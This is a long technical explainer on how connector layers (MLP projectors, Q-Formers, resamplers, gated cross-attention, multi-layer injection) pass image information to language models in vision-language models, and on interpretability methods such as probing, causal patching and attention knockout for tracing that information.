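# Analysing what connector layers pass from vision to language in multimodal models

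## How a vision encoder is connected to a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. Developers seldom train one from scratch. They take a vision encoder, which turns an image into a grid of vectors, and a language model already trained on text, and join them with new trained layers called the connector. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides VLMs into the same three parts.

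All the information a language model receives about an image passes through the connector. When a VLM misreads a chart, the encoder's vectors may never have held the relevant detail, the connector may have dropped it, or the language model may have received it but not used it. Connectors differ in how many vectors they pass on, at which layers, and whether the user's question can influence those vectors, so how an analyst can distinguish these cases depends on the connector's design.

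### Patch vectors

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer could classify images well from a plain sequence of image patches, and most vision encoders in VLMs now process images this way. The encoder cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the encoder adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position (see the survey *Vision Language Transformers*, 2023). Transformer layers then refine the vectors.

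LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 that interpretability researchers still use often, has a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches and produces one vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Its layers mix information between patches, so by the last layers a patch's vector also reflects other parts of the image. The vector for a patch in the middle of a dog may well include information about the leash at the edge of the picture.

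### Attention, the residual stream and the causal mask

The mixing happens through attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the transformer. Each position that receives information computes a query vector. Each position that offers information computes a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

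$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every query against every key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for a position is the weighted sum of the values. For example, if there are only two patches and a word's query has scaled scores of 2 and 0 against them, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors, because very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix. The queries and keys determine how much one position reads from another, but the information it receives comes from the values, so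 a large attention weight does not show what information was passed.

Self-attention and cross-attention use the same formula. In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another.

A standard layer contains two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. Each sublayer adds its output to its input, $x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x)$, apart from some normalisation. Interpretability researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, which is why many methods for tracing image information intervene there.

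A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. A causal mask keeps later tokens out of the prediction by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero. Each position therefore attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the first token of the answer from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt.

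### Projectors

The simplest connector maps each patch vector separately into the language model's input space. The first LLaVA used a single linear layer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a two-layer network, or MLP, for LLaVA-1.5:

$$t_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $v_i$ is a patch vector, $t_i$ the resulting visual token and GELU a smooth nonlinear function. ("Visual token" from here on means a vector after the connector, and "patch vector" one before it.) In the 7B model, the one with about seven billion parameters, 576 vectors of width 1,024 go in and 576 of width 4,096 come out, the width of the language model's own word embeddings. The second layer brought a small gain. With the training data held fixed, accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, went from 46.8 to 47.3,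 and the score on MME, a broader perception test, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2.

*Imp* (2024) summarises the two stages of training. The first trains only the connector, and the second trains the connector and the language model together. The language model and the visual tokens therefore adapt to each other, and training does not require visual tokens to resemble word embeddings. The projector never mixes patches, so visual token 300 comes from patch vector 300, and an analyst can map any per-token measurement back onto the image.

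The connector in Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, concatenates each group of four adjacent patch vectors and passes the result through a two-layer MLP (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A 448 × 448 image gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch vectors, which become 256 visual tokens. In the 3B model, the encoder has width 1,280 and the language model has width 2,048 (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026), so the connector reduces each group from 5,120 numbers to 2,048. LLaVA's projector instead expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. In principle, Qwen2.5-VL's reduction must lose information if the concatenated vectors use all their dimensions, but they may not.

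### Resamplers and the Q-Former

With a resampler, visual tokens no longer correspond to particular places in the image. Flamingo, an early VLM from DeepMind (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), uses a resampler with 64 learned queries, which are trained vectors that are the same for every image. These queries collect image information by cross-attention, and the module outputs 64 visual tokens however many image features it receives. Flamingo's encoder is a convolutional network, so the image features come from its final grid rather than from patch vectors. No text enters the resampler, so the visual tokens for an image are the same whatever the user asks. The learned queries are the vectors the module starts from, and each layer computes the queries in the attention formula from them.

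*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former, a more complex resampler. It has 188 million parameters, most of them initialised from the text model BERT, and 32 learned queries of width 768. With a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder at 224 × 224 pixels, its input is 257 vectors of width 1,024 (one for each of 256 patches, plus a summary vector), taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

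1. The 32 queries read one another by self-attention. Each head computes a 32 × 32 table of weights, and the queries can divide the work among themselves.
2. In every other block, the queries read the image by cross-attention. The attention queries come from the 32 vectors, the keys and values from the 257 image vectors, and each head computes a 32 × 257 table. Blocks without this step only rework what earlier ones collected.
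3. A feed-forward network processes each of the 32 vectors separately.

The output is a 32 × 768 matrix, so 24,576 numbers replace the original 263,168. A linear layer then maps each row to the width of the language model, which receives the resulting 32 visual tokens before the text.

Li and colleagues trained this connector in two stages on 129 million images. The first stage uses no large language model. The image encoder stays frozen, a text branch shares the Q-Former's self-attention layers, and three losses are used together, each with its own attention mask. For contrastive learning, queries and text cannot attend to each other, and the similarity of an image and a caption is the highest similarity between the caption's vector and any query output. For text generation, the caption's tokens can attend to the queries but not to the image, so all the image information the caption needs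 has to pass through the queries. For matching, queries and text attend to each other freely, and a classifier predicts whether the image and text belong together. In the second stage, the Q-Former feeds a frozen language model through a linear layer, and both the Q-Former and the linear layer are trained on the language model's prediction loss on the text.

Li and colleagues describe the trained Q-Former as an information bottleneck that passes on useful visual information and removes what is irrelevant. But captions determined what counted as relevant during training, and about half of them were written by a captioning model and then filtered. Training therefore does little to make a Q-Former keep details that captions don't mention, even if a user later asks about them.

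Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, addressed this by feeding the user's instruction to the Q-Former as well. The instruction's tokens join the learned queries in the self-attention layers, so what the queries take from the image can depend on the request. Only the Q-Former changes during this tuning. For a decoder-only language model, Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding*, write the whole system as

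$$\omega = l_d\big([\,p,\; Q(t_q, v(i), p)\,]\big),$$

with $i$ the image, $v$ the encoder, $t_q$ the learned queries, $Q$ the Q-Former, $l_d$ the language model and $p$ the prompt, which appears twice. Without the inner $p$, the version with the FlanT5-XL language model fell from 70.4 to 63.4 on ScienceQA questions with images and from 48.4 to 45.9 on GQA. For an analyst the second $p$ matters a good deal: in InstructBLIP, image and text have already met before the language model begins.

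Choraria and colleagues also tested where in the language model the Q-Former's output should go. They passed the same text through a Q-Former and FlanT5, and found that a linear map from the Q-Former's outputs fitted FlanT5's encoder outputs more closely than its input embeddings. Feeding in the queries after the encoder, along with the encoded prompt, raised accuracy on visual questions from 57.7 to 63.3 percent. The fitting test used only text and a Q-Former with its initial BERT weights, and the trained models were small, so the results are better evidence of how BERT-like vectors fit a language model than of how a fully trained BLIP-2 behaves.

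Projectors have since displaced Q-Formers in most general-purpose VLMs. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 62.0 on GQA, against 49.2 for InstructBLIP with the 7B version of the same language model. However, LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on GQA's images, at higher resolution and with its language model unfrozen, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the connector. Lower pretraining requirements did influence the shift to projectors, as LLaVA's connector needed about 600,000 image-text pairs, compared with 129 million for InstructBLIP's.

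### Gated cross-attention

The connectors above can all place their output in the language model's input sequence. Flamingo does not do this. Its developers froze the language model and put new cross-attention layers between the old ones, in which text tokens read the resampler's 64 visual tokens. Each new layer updates the residual stream $h$ at a text position by

$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(a)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h, V),$$

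where $V$ here holds the visual tokens and $a$ is a single trained number, the gate. A gated feed-forward layer follows.

The gate starts at $a = 0$. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the new layers add nothing at first, and the model begins training with exactly the outputs of the original language model. If the gate started open, the randomly initialised layers would add noise that the language model was never trained to handle. At the first step, the attention weights receive no gradient, because their gradient carries the factor $\tanh(a)$. The gate can still learn, because its own gradient carries the factor $1 - \tanh^2(a)$, which equals one at zero. Once the gate has moved away from zero, the attention weights begin to learn too. The gate values after training can also serve as a measurement, but they are easy to misread.

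Meta adopted the design for its Llama models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer, with the text weights frozen so that performance on pure text cannot suffer. Still images do not go through a resampler. The developers had found that encoders trained to match captions lose fine-grained information about location, so they gave the language model the outputs of five earlier encoder layers as well as the final output, for a total of 7,680 numbers per patch. The connector is large, with about 100 billion parameters in the cross-attention layers of the largest model. Llama 3.2 Vision, the version Meta released, also has tanh gates. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an image size of 560 × 560 pixels and a grid of 40 × 40 patches for the 11B version.

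| Model | Out of the encoder | Connector | Available to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 576 × 1,024 | two-layer MLP | 576 × 4,096, in the input sequence |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 448-pixel image | 1,024 × 1,280 | merging of four, then MLP | 256 × 2,048, in the input sequence |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-L/14 | 257 × 1,024 | Q-Former and linear layer | 32 tokens, in the input sequence |
| Flamingo | grid of variable size | resampler and gated cross-attention | 64 tokens, through added layers |
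| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, 560-pixel image | 1,600 × 7,680 | gated cross-attention | 1,600 vectors, through added layers |

### Token insertion against cross-attention

The connector's shape and the way its output enters the language model are separate choices. Idefics2, for instance, combines a resampler with token insertion, the placing of visual tokens in the input sequence, where ordinary self-attention reads them. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, set the two ways of entering side by side. Let an image with visual tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$ follow text token $x_K$. With insertion, a later text token $x_T$ computes one attention operation over everything before it,

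$$\mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid x_{1\dots K},\, y_{1\dots N},\, x_{K+1\dots T}),$$

where MHA is multi-head attention and the bar separates the reader from what it reads. With cross-attention, $x_T$ computes $\mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid y_{1\dots N})$ in one layer and $\mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid x_{1\dots T})$ in another, and the model adds up the results.

When a model inserts visual tokens into the text sequence, a single softmax covers both text and image, so a text token can give the image almost no weight. In a cross-attention layer that attends only to visual tokens, the weights on those tokens sum to one even if the image is irrelevant to the next word, so only the gate or the size of the value vectors can reduce the image's influence. Attention maps from the two kinds of model therefore can't be compared directly.

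The two designs also differ in what happens to the visual tokens in deeper layers. An inserted visual token has its own residual stream, which every layer updates through self-attention and the feed-forward network, just as it does for a text token. The visual tokens at layer 20 are therefore different vectors from those the connector produced. In a standard cross-attention model, the visual tokens don't change, and each cross-attention layer computes new keys and values from them. Any refinement inside the language model has to happen at the text positions.

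When visual tokens are inserted into the language model's input sequence, the causal mask largely determines which tokens can attend to which. Visual tokens can attend to earlier visual tokens and to any text before the image. Question tokens, the text tokens of the user's prompt, usually come after the image, so they can attend to the visual tokens. Visual tokens can attend to the question only if it comes before the image. With cross-attention, visual tokens don't attend to anything in the language model. In Flamingo, each text token attends directly only to the most recent image and gets information about older images through earlier text tokens that attended to them.

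### Injection at several layers

Some newer models insert visual tokens and then add more visual information further up. The idea comes from DeepStack, a 2024 model that gave the language model a low-resolution view of the image at the input and higher-resolution crops at the next few layers. Qwen3-VL adapts it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an ordinary merger for the main visual tokens, plus features from three levels of the vision encoder, each with a merger $M_\ell$ of its own. The model adds their outputs to the first three language model layers at the visual positions:

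$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + M_\ell\big(f_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, 2, 3,$$

with $f_i^{(\ell)}$ the four neighbouring encoder vectors that belong to visual token $i$. The sequence gets no longer. One trap lies in the layer numbers: *ReLoop-UME* (2026) places the injection in Qwen3-VL-2B at language model layers 5, 11 and 17, which contradicts Qwen's own report. Those are most likely the layers of the vision encoder that supply the features.

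If an analyst patches or removes only the visual tokens at the input of such a model, visual information can still enter through the other entries. How much that matters varies from one trained model to the next. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph for some entries and not for others, then asked the model what colour the object was. In the original DeepStack, recolouring only the later entries changed 63 percent of the answers, and recolouring only the main entry changed 5 percent. In Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B, recolouring only the main entry changed 65 to 74 percent of the answers, and recolouring only the later entries changed none. The later entries in Qwen can still affect performance, though. Blurring the image at all entries lowered the 32B model's score on a synthetic task by 50 points, and supplying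 sharp features at the later entries alone restored 48 of those points.

### Designs in use in 2026

Models with public weights usually use token insertion through an MLP, as Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 do. Injection at several layers is becoming more common. For example, *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) feeds features from every fourth encoder layer into every fourth layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model. The language models are also changing. *ReLoop-UME* reports that 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of a separate key and value for every token. Methods that block one token from attending to another apply directly only to the other six layers.

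Cross-attention has come back into use for inputs such as live video, where inserted visual tokens would accumulate in memory as keys and values at every layer. Böhle and colleagues simulated live captioning with a model of about two billion parameters that wrote five text tokens per frame. The model processed 6.8 frames per second with cross-attention and 1.2 with insertion, and cross-attention used about a fifth as much memory. In a matched comparison, cross-attention was a few percent less accurate on most benchmarks. There are also hybrids, such as *ViCA* (2026), in which text tokens attend to the image in only 8 of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B.

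The Q-Former is still used in a smaller, local form. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1, built for extracting data from documents, applies it to windows of 4 × 4 patches and gets 2 × 2 visual tokens from each, according to the model's documentation, *Granite4Vision*. vLLM's code documentation, *granite4 vision*, lists eight points at which the language model receives the results. In speech recognition, *NLE* (2026) uses a one-layer Q-Former that turns each window of 15 audio frames into 3 vectors. Each query starts from the average of its own five frames, so it varies with the input. With windows this small, each output of a Q-Former again corresponds to a known stretch of sound or patch of the page. BLIP-2 did not guarantee this, because each of its 32 queries could read the whole image. Audio models use projectors too, and *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (2026) connects its spatial audio encoder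 to the language model with a two-layer network much like LLaVA's.

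## Setting up the analysis: possible routes, test pairs and baselines

### Present, readable and used

Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and a VLM answers that the light is green. An analyst can ask three questions about any set of vectors inside the model. Is the colour present, meaning that some computation, however complicated, could recover it from the vectors? Is it readable, meaning that the next stage can extract it with its existing weights? Did the model use it for this answer?

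To test whether the information is present, the analyst trains a second network to recover the colour, or the original patch vectors, from the vectors being tested. If this works on new images, the information is there, unless the network could have predicted it from something else, such as stopped cars. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because a larger network or more training data might have recovered it.

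Testing readability requires weaker methods, such as a linear probe or the logit lens. A linear probe is a classifier that computes only weighted sums of a vector's numbers. The logit lens applies the language model's final normalisation and output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and shows which words score highest. Both methods only approximate readability, because neither is identical to the layer that processes the vector next.

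Only an intervention can show that the model uses a piece of information. In causal patching, the analyst replaces vectors with those from a run on another image, such as one with a different traffic light, and checks whether the answer changes to match. In attention knockout, the analyst stops chosen tokens from attending to others and measures how the answer changes. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that knockout tests only whether a model can do without a connection. If the model can get the same information another way, blocking the connection it normally relies on may not reduce accuracy.

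How easily information can be read from a model's representations does not always match how much the model uses it. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, gave VLMs degraded photographs and copied in visual tokens from the clean versions. In the five models they probed, a linear probe and the logit lens could still read the answer at layers where this copying no longer corrected the model's answer. Conversely, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B's residual stream that very strongly affected the model's output. That direction distinguished two kinds of text problem with only 54 percent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 percent.

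Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, turn the distinction into a quantity: the share $\mu$ of a model's errors in which its vectors did hold the evidence for the right answer. A probe can only estimate $\mu$, since it sometimes misses evidence and sometimes guesses. Suppose it detects evidence that is present with probability $a$. It must then report evidence in at least $\mu a$ of the errors, so $\mu$ is at most the reported share divided by $a$. The same reasoning about absent evidence gives a lower bound. To estimate the two detection rates, they edit the images, for example by drawing a box around the object ($M_+$) or blurring it ($M_-$):

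$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{P(M=1)}{P(M_+=1)},$$

where $M=1$ means that the probe reports evidence, and all probabilities are over errors. If a probe reports evidence in 70 percent of errors, in 80 percent after highlighting, and in 10 percent after blurring, $\mu$ lies between 67 and 87.5 percent.

The bounds depend on how well the edits imitate present and absent evidence. If blurring also removes cues that would cause probe errors on an ordinary image, the lower bound is too high. Calling evidence "unused" is also an inference, because the definition covers any error made with the evidence present, and the model may have used the evidence but given something else more weight.

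### Listing the routes

Before measuring anything, the analyst can use the attention masks and the model's wiring to work out which routes image information could take. The analyst divides the input positions into groups, then draws an arrow from group A to group B wherever some layer lets B attend to A. Every chain of arrows from the visual tokens to the last position is a possible route.

In LLaVA-1.5, the usual order is visual tokens, question tokens, the chat template's markers, and the last position. Image information can go directly to the last position or first pass through the question, the markers, or both, which makes four routes. Each step takes an attention layer, so information that goes through the question has to reach the question tokens in an earlier layer than the one that moves it to the last position. If the question comes before the image, the question tokens can't receive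 image information, so only the direct route and the route through the markers remain.

| Design | Where image information enters the language model | Can the question change the visual tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, image first | visual tokens at the input | no |
| LLaVA-1.5, question first | visual tokens at the input | yes, inside the language model |
| InstructBLIP | visual tokens at the input | yes, inside the Q-Former |
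| Qwen3-VL, image first | visual tokens at the input and in the first three layers | no |
| Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision | text positions, at every cross-attention layer | no |

Some models have additional routes. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* that visual tokens in Gemma 3 also attend to later visual tokens. A change to one visual token can therefore affect those before and after it. The linear-attention layers of Qwen3.5 add a route that attention knockout can't block. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. A linear projection feeds 280 visual tokens directly into the language model, whose early layers may do some of the processing that an encoder would do.

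The token groups need careful definition. Salazar and colleagues leave the template's markers out of their text group and treat the last position separately. When they blocked the last position's access to the question, accuracy hardly changed. One explanation they give is that the information passed through the markers. Bhutani and colleagues count everything after the image as text, including the last position, so a finding that "the text tokens carry the answer" means different things in the two papers.

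### What a connector can and cannot add

Let $F$ be a fact about the image, $V$ everything the encoder passes to the connector, and $Z$ the connector's output. The mutual information

$$I(F;V)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(F,V)}{p(F)\,p(V)}\right]$$

measures, in bits, how much knowing $V$ reduces uncertainty about $F$. If red and green lights are equally common and $V$ settles the colour, it is one bit. The connector computes $Z$ from $V$ alone, so the three form a Markov chain $F \to V \to Z$: given $V$, the fact has no further influence on $Z$. The data processing inequality then says that

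$$I(F;V)\;\ge\;I(F;Z).$$

So a connector cannot add information about the image, and training it cannot recover a detail the encoder has dropped. This holds only if $V$ includes every feature the connector receives. Llama 3.2 Vision also passes on features from five earlier encoder layers, so a fact missing from the final layer may still reach the connector through them. In InstructBLIP, the connector also receives the question, and the inequality holds for each fixed question.

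It does not follow that $Z$ is harder to read. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study a classifier that learns the centres of two Gaussian classes from $N$ examples each and assigns new points to the nearer centre. In $d$ dimensions its error rate is approximately

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}+1}}\right),$$

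where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $S$ measures how well separated the classes are. Take $S=4$, $N=10$ and $d=1{,}000$. The error is about 30 percent. Now project the data down to 100 dimensions while keeping the direction in which the classes differ, and the error drops to about 10 percent. The projection added no information. It removed dimensions in which a classifier with few examples mostly picks up noise. A classifier that knew the true centres would err 2.3 percent of the time with or without it.

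A language model is a far more complicated reader, so this proves only that such gains are possible. Results from Qwen2.5-VL hint at one. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) searched for photographs of the same bird species using vectors from before and after the connector. With Qwen2.5-VL, the top result was right 4.2 percent of the time before the connector and 10.7 percent after it. Accuracy fell with LLaVA and Idefics2.

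### Why counting numbers does not measure information

A tempting shortcut is to compare the size of the connector's input and output. For the models in *Lost in Embeddings*, the count is:

| Model | Before the connector | After the connector | Before : after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 = 663,552 | 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 | 2.5 : 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 576 × 1,280 = 737,280 | 144 × 3,584 = 516,096 | 1.4 : 1 |
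| LLaVA 7B | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 | 1 : 4 |

The output of LLaVA's connector is four times the size of its input, but by the data processing inequality it holds no more information about the image. The output of Idefics2's connector is smaller than its input but doesn't necessarily hold less information, because the numbers in patch vectors are partly redundant. Its 262,144 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 4.2 million bits, more than the 2.7 million in an uncompressed 336 × 336 colour image. Answering most questions about an image takes very little of this information. For example, it takes two bits to specify which of four equally likely positions an object occupies, and a connector could lose those two bits even if its output is larger than its input.

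Distances between vectors do not directly measure information loss either. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 loses nothing, since dividing by 100 undoes it, but it can change which images are nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between losing information irrecoverably and changing the geometry of the vectors.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

The most useful test material is a pair of images that differ in one fact. The question is the same for both, so any difference between the two runs must come from the image. Salazar and colleagues drew coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid. They tested recognition by changing only the shape, and localisation by changing only its position. For photographs with a left-or-right answer, they mirrored the image. Mirroring reverses the answer but also changes almost every patch, so a mirrored pair can't show which visual tokens matter.

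Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built 60 image pairs for that purpose. Each pair comes with a request that is safe for one image and unsafe for the other, such as asking whether to cross when the light is green in one and red in the other. They made the changes with a generative editor, which also altered pixels elsewhere, so they pasted only the edited region into the original image. The final pairs differ in a median of 2.65 percent of the picture. Both images in a pair have the same size, so each visual token covers the same area in both. The encoder can still spread the difference to tokens outside the edited region.

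They also ask a plain perception question about each edit, such as whether the light is red. In 61 of the 78 cases where one of three models judged an unsafe image safe, that model answered the perception question correctly. In those 61 cases, the visual fact was available to the model when it answered the perception question but had too little effect on its safety judgment.

Analysts usually keep only pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images. Patching measures how far the answer moves from one image's answer towards the other's, which is impossible if the model gives the same answer to both. This filtering makes the sample selective. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues could trace 28, 15 and 23 of their 60 image pairs in the three models, and the results from those pairs describe how the models succeed. Bhutani and colleagues instead keep images that the model gets right when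 clean and wrong when degraded.

The correct answer for the image that supplies the copied vectors also matters. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined errors on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. In 68 to 91 percent of errors, depending on the model, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at some middle layer, yet patching corrected almost none of them. Zhang concludes that the model was not using this signal. But the patches came from images with the opposite correct answer. If the model wrongly says "no", the patch comes from an image where it correctly says "no", so a successful transfer would leave the answer at "no". Patching would therefore have corrected few errors whether or not the model was using the signal.

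### Baselines and prompt format

A no-image baseline shows how much the model can do from the question alone. In the tests by Salazar and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 24 to 25 percent on the shape tasks with a black image, about the same as guessing among four options. It scored higher with a black image on two-object questions about COCO photographs, at 36.6 percent, because everyday scenes are partly predictable. With the real photographs it scored 76.8 percent.

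It helps to run more than one version of the baseline. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also have 57 pairs that share an image and differ in one word of the request. Qwen2.5-VL 32B judged 43 of them correctly with the image, 23 without any image, 17 with a grey image and 16 on average with an image from another pair. InternVL3 scored higher with a grey image than with no image, 23 against 16. When a caption replaced the image, scores recovered to 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 38 for InternVL3, so the models need facts from the image to judge these pairs but can get them from text.

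The baseline can also go into the measurement. Bhutani and colleagues replaced visual tokens with those of a grey image at layer $\ell$ and recorded the share $\rho(\ell)$ of correct answers that survived. Some survive even at layer 0, so they rescale:

$$B(\ell)=\frac{\rho(\ell)-\rho(0)}{1-\rho(0)}.$$

If 40 percent of answers survive at layer 0 and 70 percent at layer 10, then $B(10)=0.5$, which means that half of the answers that depended on the image no longer need the visual tokens from layer 10 on.

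Prompt format can change the result. A multiple-choice prompt puts the candidate answers into the text, where later tokens can combine them with image information. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the choices moved object recognition towards a route through the text, while rewording the question did not change the main route. The order of the choices can also matter, so Bhutani and colleagues shuffle it and take the majority answer for each image. With open prompts, the model's most likely word may not be a valid answer. When Qwen3-VL-4B was asked where a shape was, its most likely word was "center" for 184 of 400 clean images, although the shape was never in the centre. It was right every time when only the four valid answers were scored.

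### Choosing what to compare with

A counterfactual image is not always available, and many studies compare the clean image with a damaged one instead.

| Contrast | What it changes | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on vectors | everything, by an amount the analyst picks | may produce vectors unlike any in training, or fail to change the answer |
| Blur or low light | fine detail or contrast | coarse facts survive, and results can depend on strength |
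| Blank image | every fact at once | offers no competing answer, so the model may guess or use a fallback route |
| Counterfactual image | ideally one fact | editing artefacts, or other differences between the two pictures |

Early work corrupted inputs with noise. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced causal tracing for the VLM BLIP, reported that more noise did not always mean worse performance and could not explain why. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared noise with pairs of real images. In the feed-forward networks, only the last layer appeared important when they used noise, but the middle layers appeared important when they used image pairs. They also tried generated counterfactual images, which gave similar results but sometimes had flaws such as extra fingers.

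Later results are more favourable to noise in one respect. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens of unsafe images. When this changed the verdict, the layer from which the last position carried the verdict was within two layers of the one they had found with counterfactual images. The main problem in that experiment was that noise often had too little effect, changing the verdict for only 28 of 66 pairs.

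The size of a measured effect is less stable. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, restored single vectors in the vision encoders of several VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5, the strongest vector recovered on average 95 percent of the lost score after diffusion-type noise and 64 percent after blur. In their Qwen model, the figures were 54 percent after noise and 80 percent after blur. Ranking the two models by these figures would give a different order for each type of corruption, though the noise results varied widely between runs.

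One remedy is to match the corruptions by how much they lower accuracy. Bhutani and colleagues set the strength of blur, noise and low light to aim for a 15-point drop. The layer at which restoring visual tokens stopped working then differed by at most 1.44 layers between the three, in models with 28 to 48 layers. Real dark photographs may behave differently. They have no clean version to copy tokens from, but in the grey-image test the models stopped relying on the visual tokens more than two layers earlier for these photographs than for the clean benchmark images.

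Blank or noise images can show only that the text tokens are able to supply the answer when the image doesn't contradict them. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise, black or white and copied in text tokens from a run on the real image. Qwen3-VL-4B still named the photographed object correctly 82 percent of the time with noise and 92 percent with black or white. When the replacement image showed a different object, the model's answer almost always matched that image.

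Bhutani and colleagues also check that each intervention works before they interpret a null result. Setting the chosen vectors to zero must change at least one answer, and restoring all the clean vectors at the earliest point must bring back the clean answer. Without these checks, they could mistake a bug in the code for evidence that part of the model has no effect.

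## Measuring what survives the connector

An analyst can compare a connector's input with its output without intervening on the model. A probe tests for one chosen fact. Neighbour overlap measures whether images that are close together before the connector stay close after it, and a reconstruction network tries to recover the patch vectors from the visual tokens. These methods cannot show that the language model uses the information, but they are practical to run first because they usually need only the encoder and the connector and so take little compute.

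### Training a probe

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether visual tokens hold the colour of a traffic light.

1. Run labelled photographs through the frozen encoder and connector, and save the visual tokens.
2. Combine each image's tokens into one vector $f$, by averaging them or by joining them end to end.
3. Standardise each coordinate, $\tilde f = (f-\mu)/\sigma$, with the mean and standard deviation of the training images.
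4. Train a linear classifier, $z = W\tilde f + b$, to predict the colour.
5. Choose the learning rate on a second set of images and measure accuracy on a third, ideally photographed somewhere else.
6. Do the same with the patch vectors, and compare the two accuracies.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed small VLMs using simulated traffic scenes that differed in one fact. They standardised the activation coordinates because their spread varied a lot between layers, which can make a probe harder to train at one layer than at another. Standardising doesn't change whether a linear boundary between the classes exists.

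They also corrected accuracy for guessing. With observed accuracy $a_o$ and chance accuracy $a_c$, the corrected value is

$$a' = \frac{a_o-a_c}{1-a_c},$$

or zero if the probe does worse than chance. An accuracy of 60 percent becomes 0.5 for a count with five possible values but only 0.2 for a choice between left and right. Small test sets need caution too. Theodoridis and colleagues had 50 test images per class, and 90 percent accuracy on 100 images has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 94 percent. A drop of five points at the connector could easily be noise.

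The comparison in step 6 matters because the encoder may already have lost the fact. Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, used a small Q-Former to probe Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder. Camera movements such as pans and tilts became harder to recover in the encoder's deeper blocks, before the features reached the connector.

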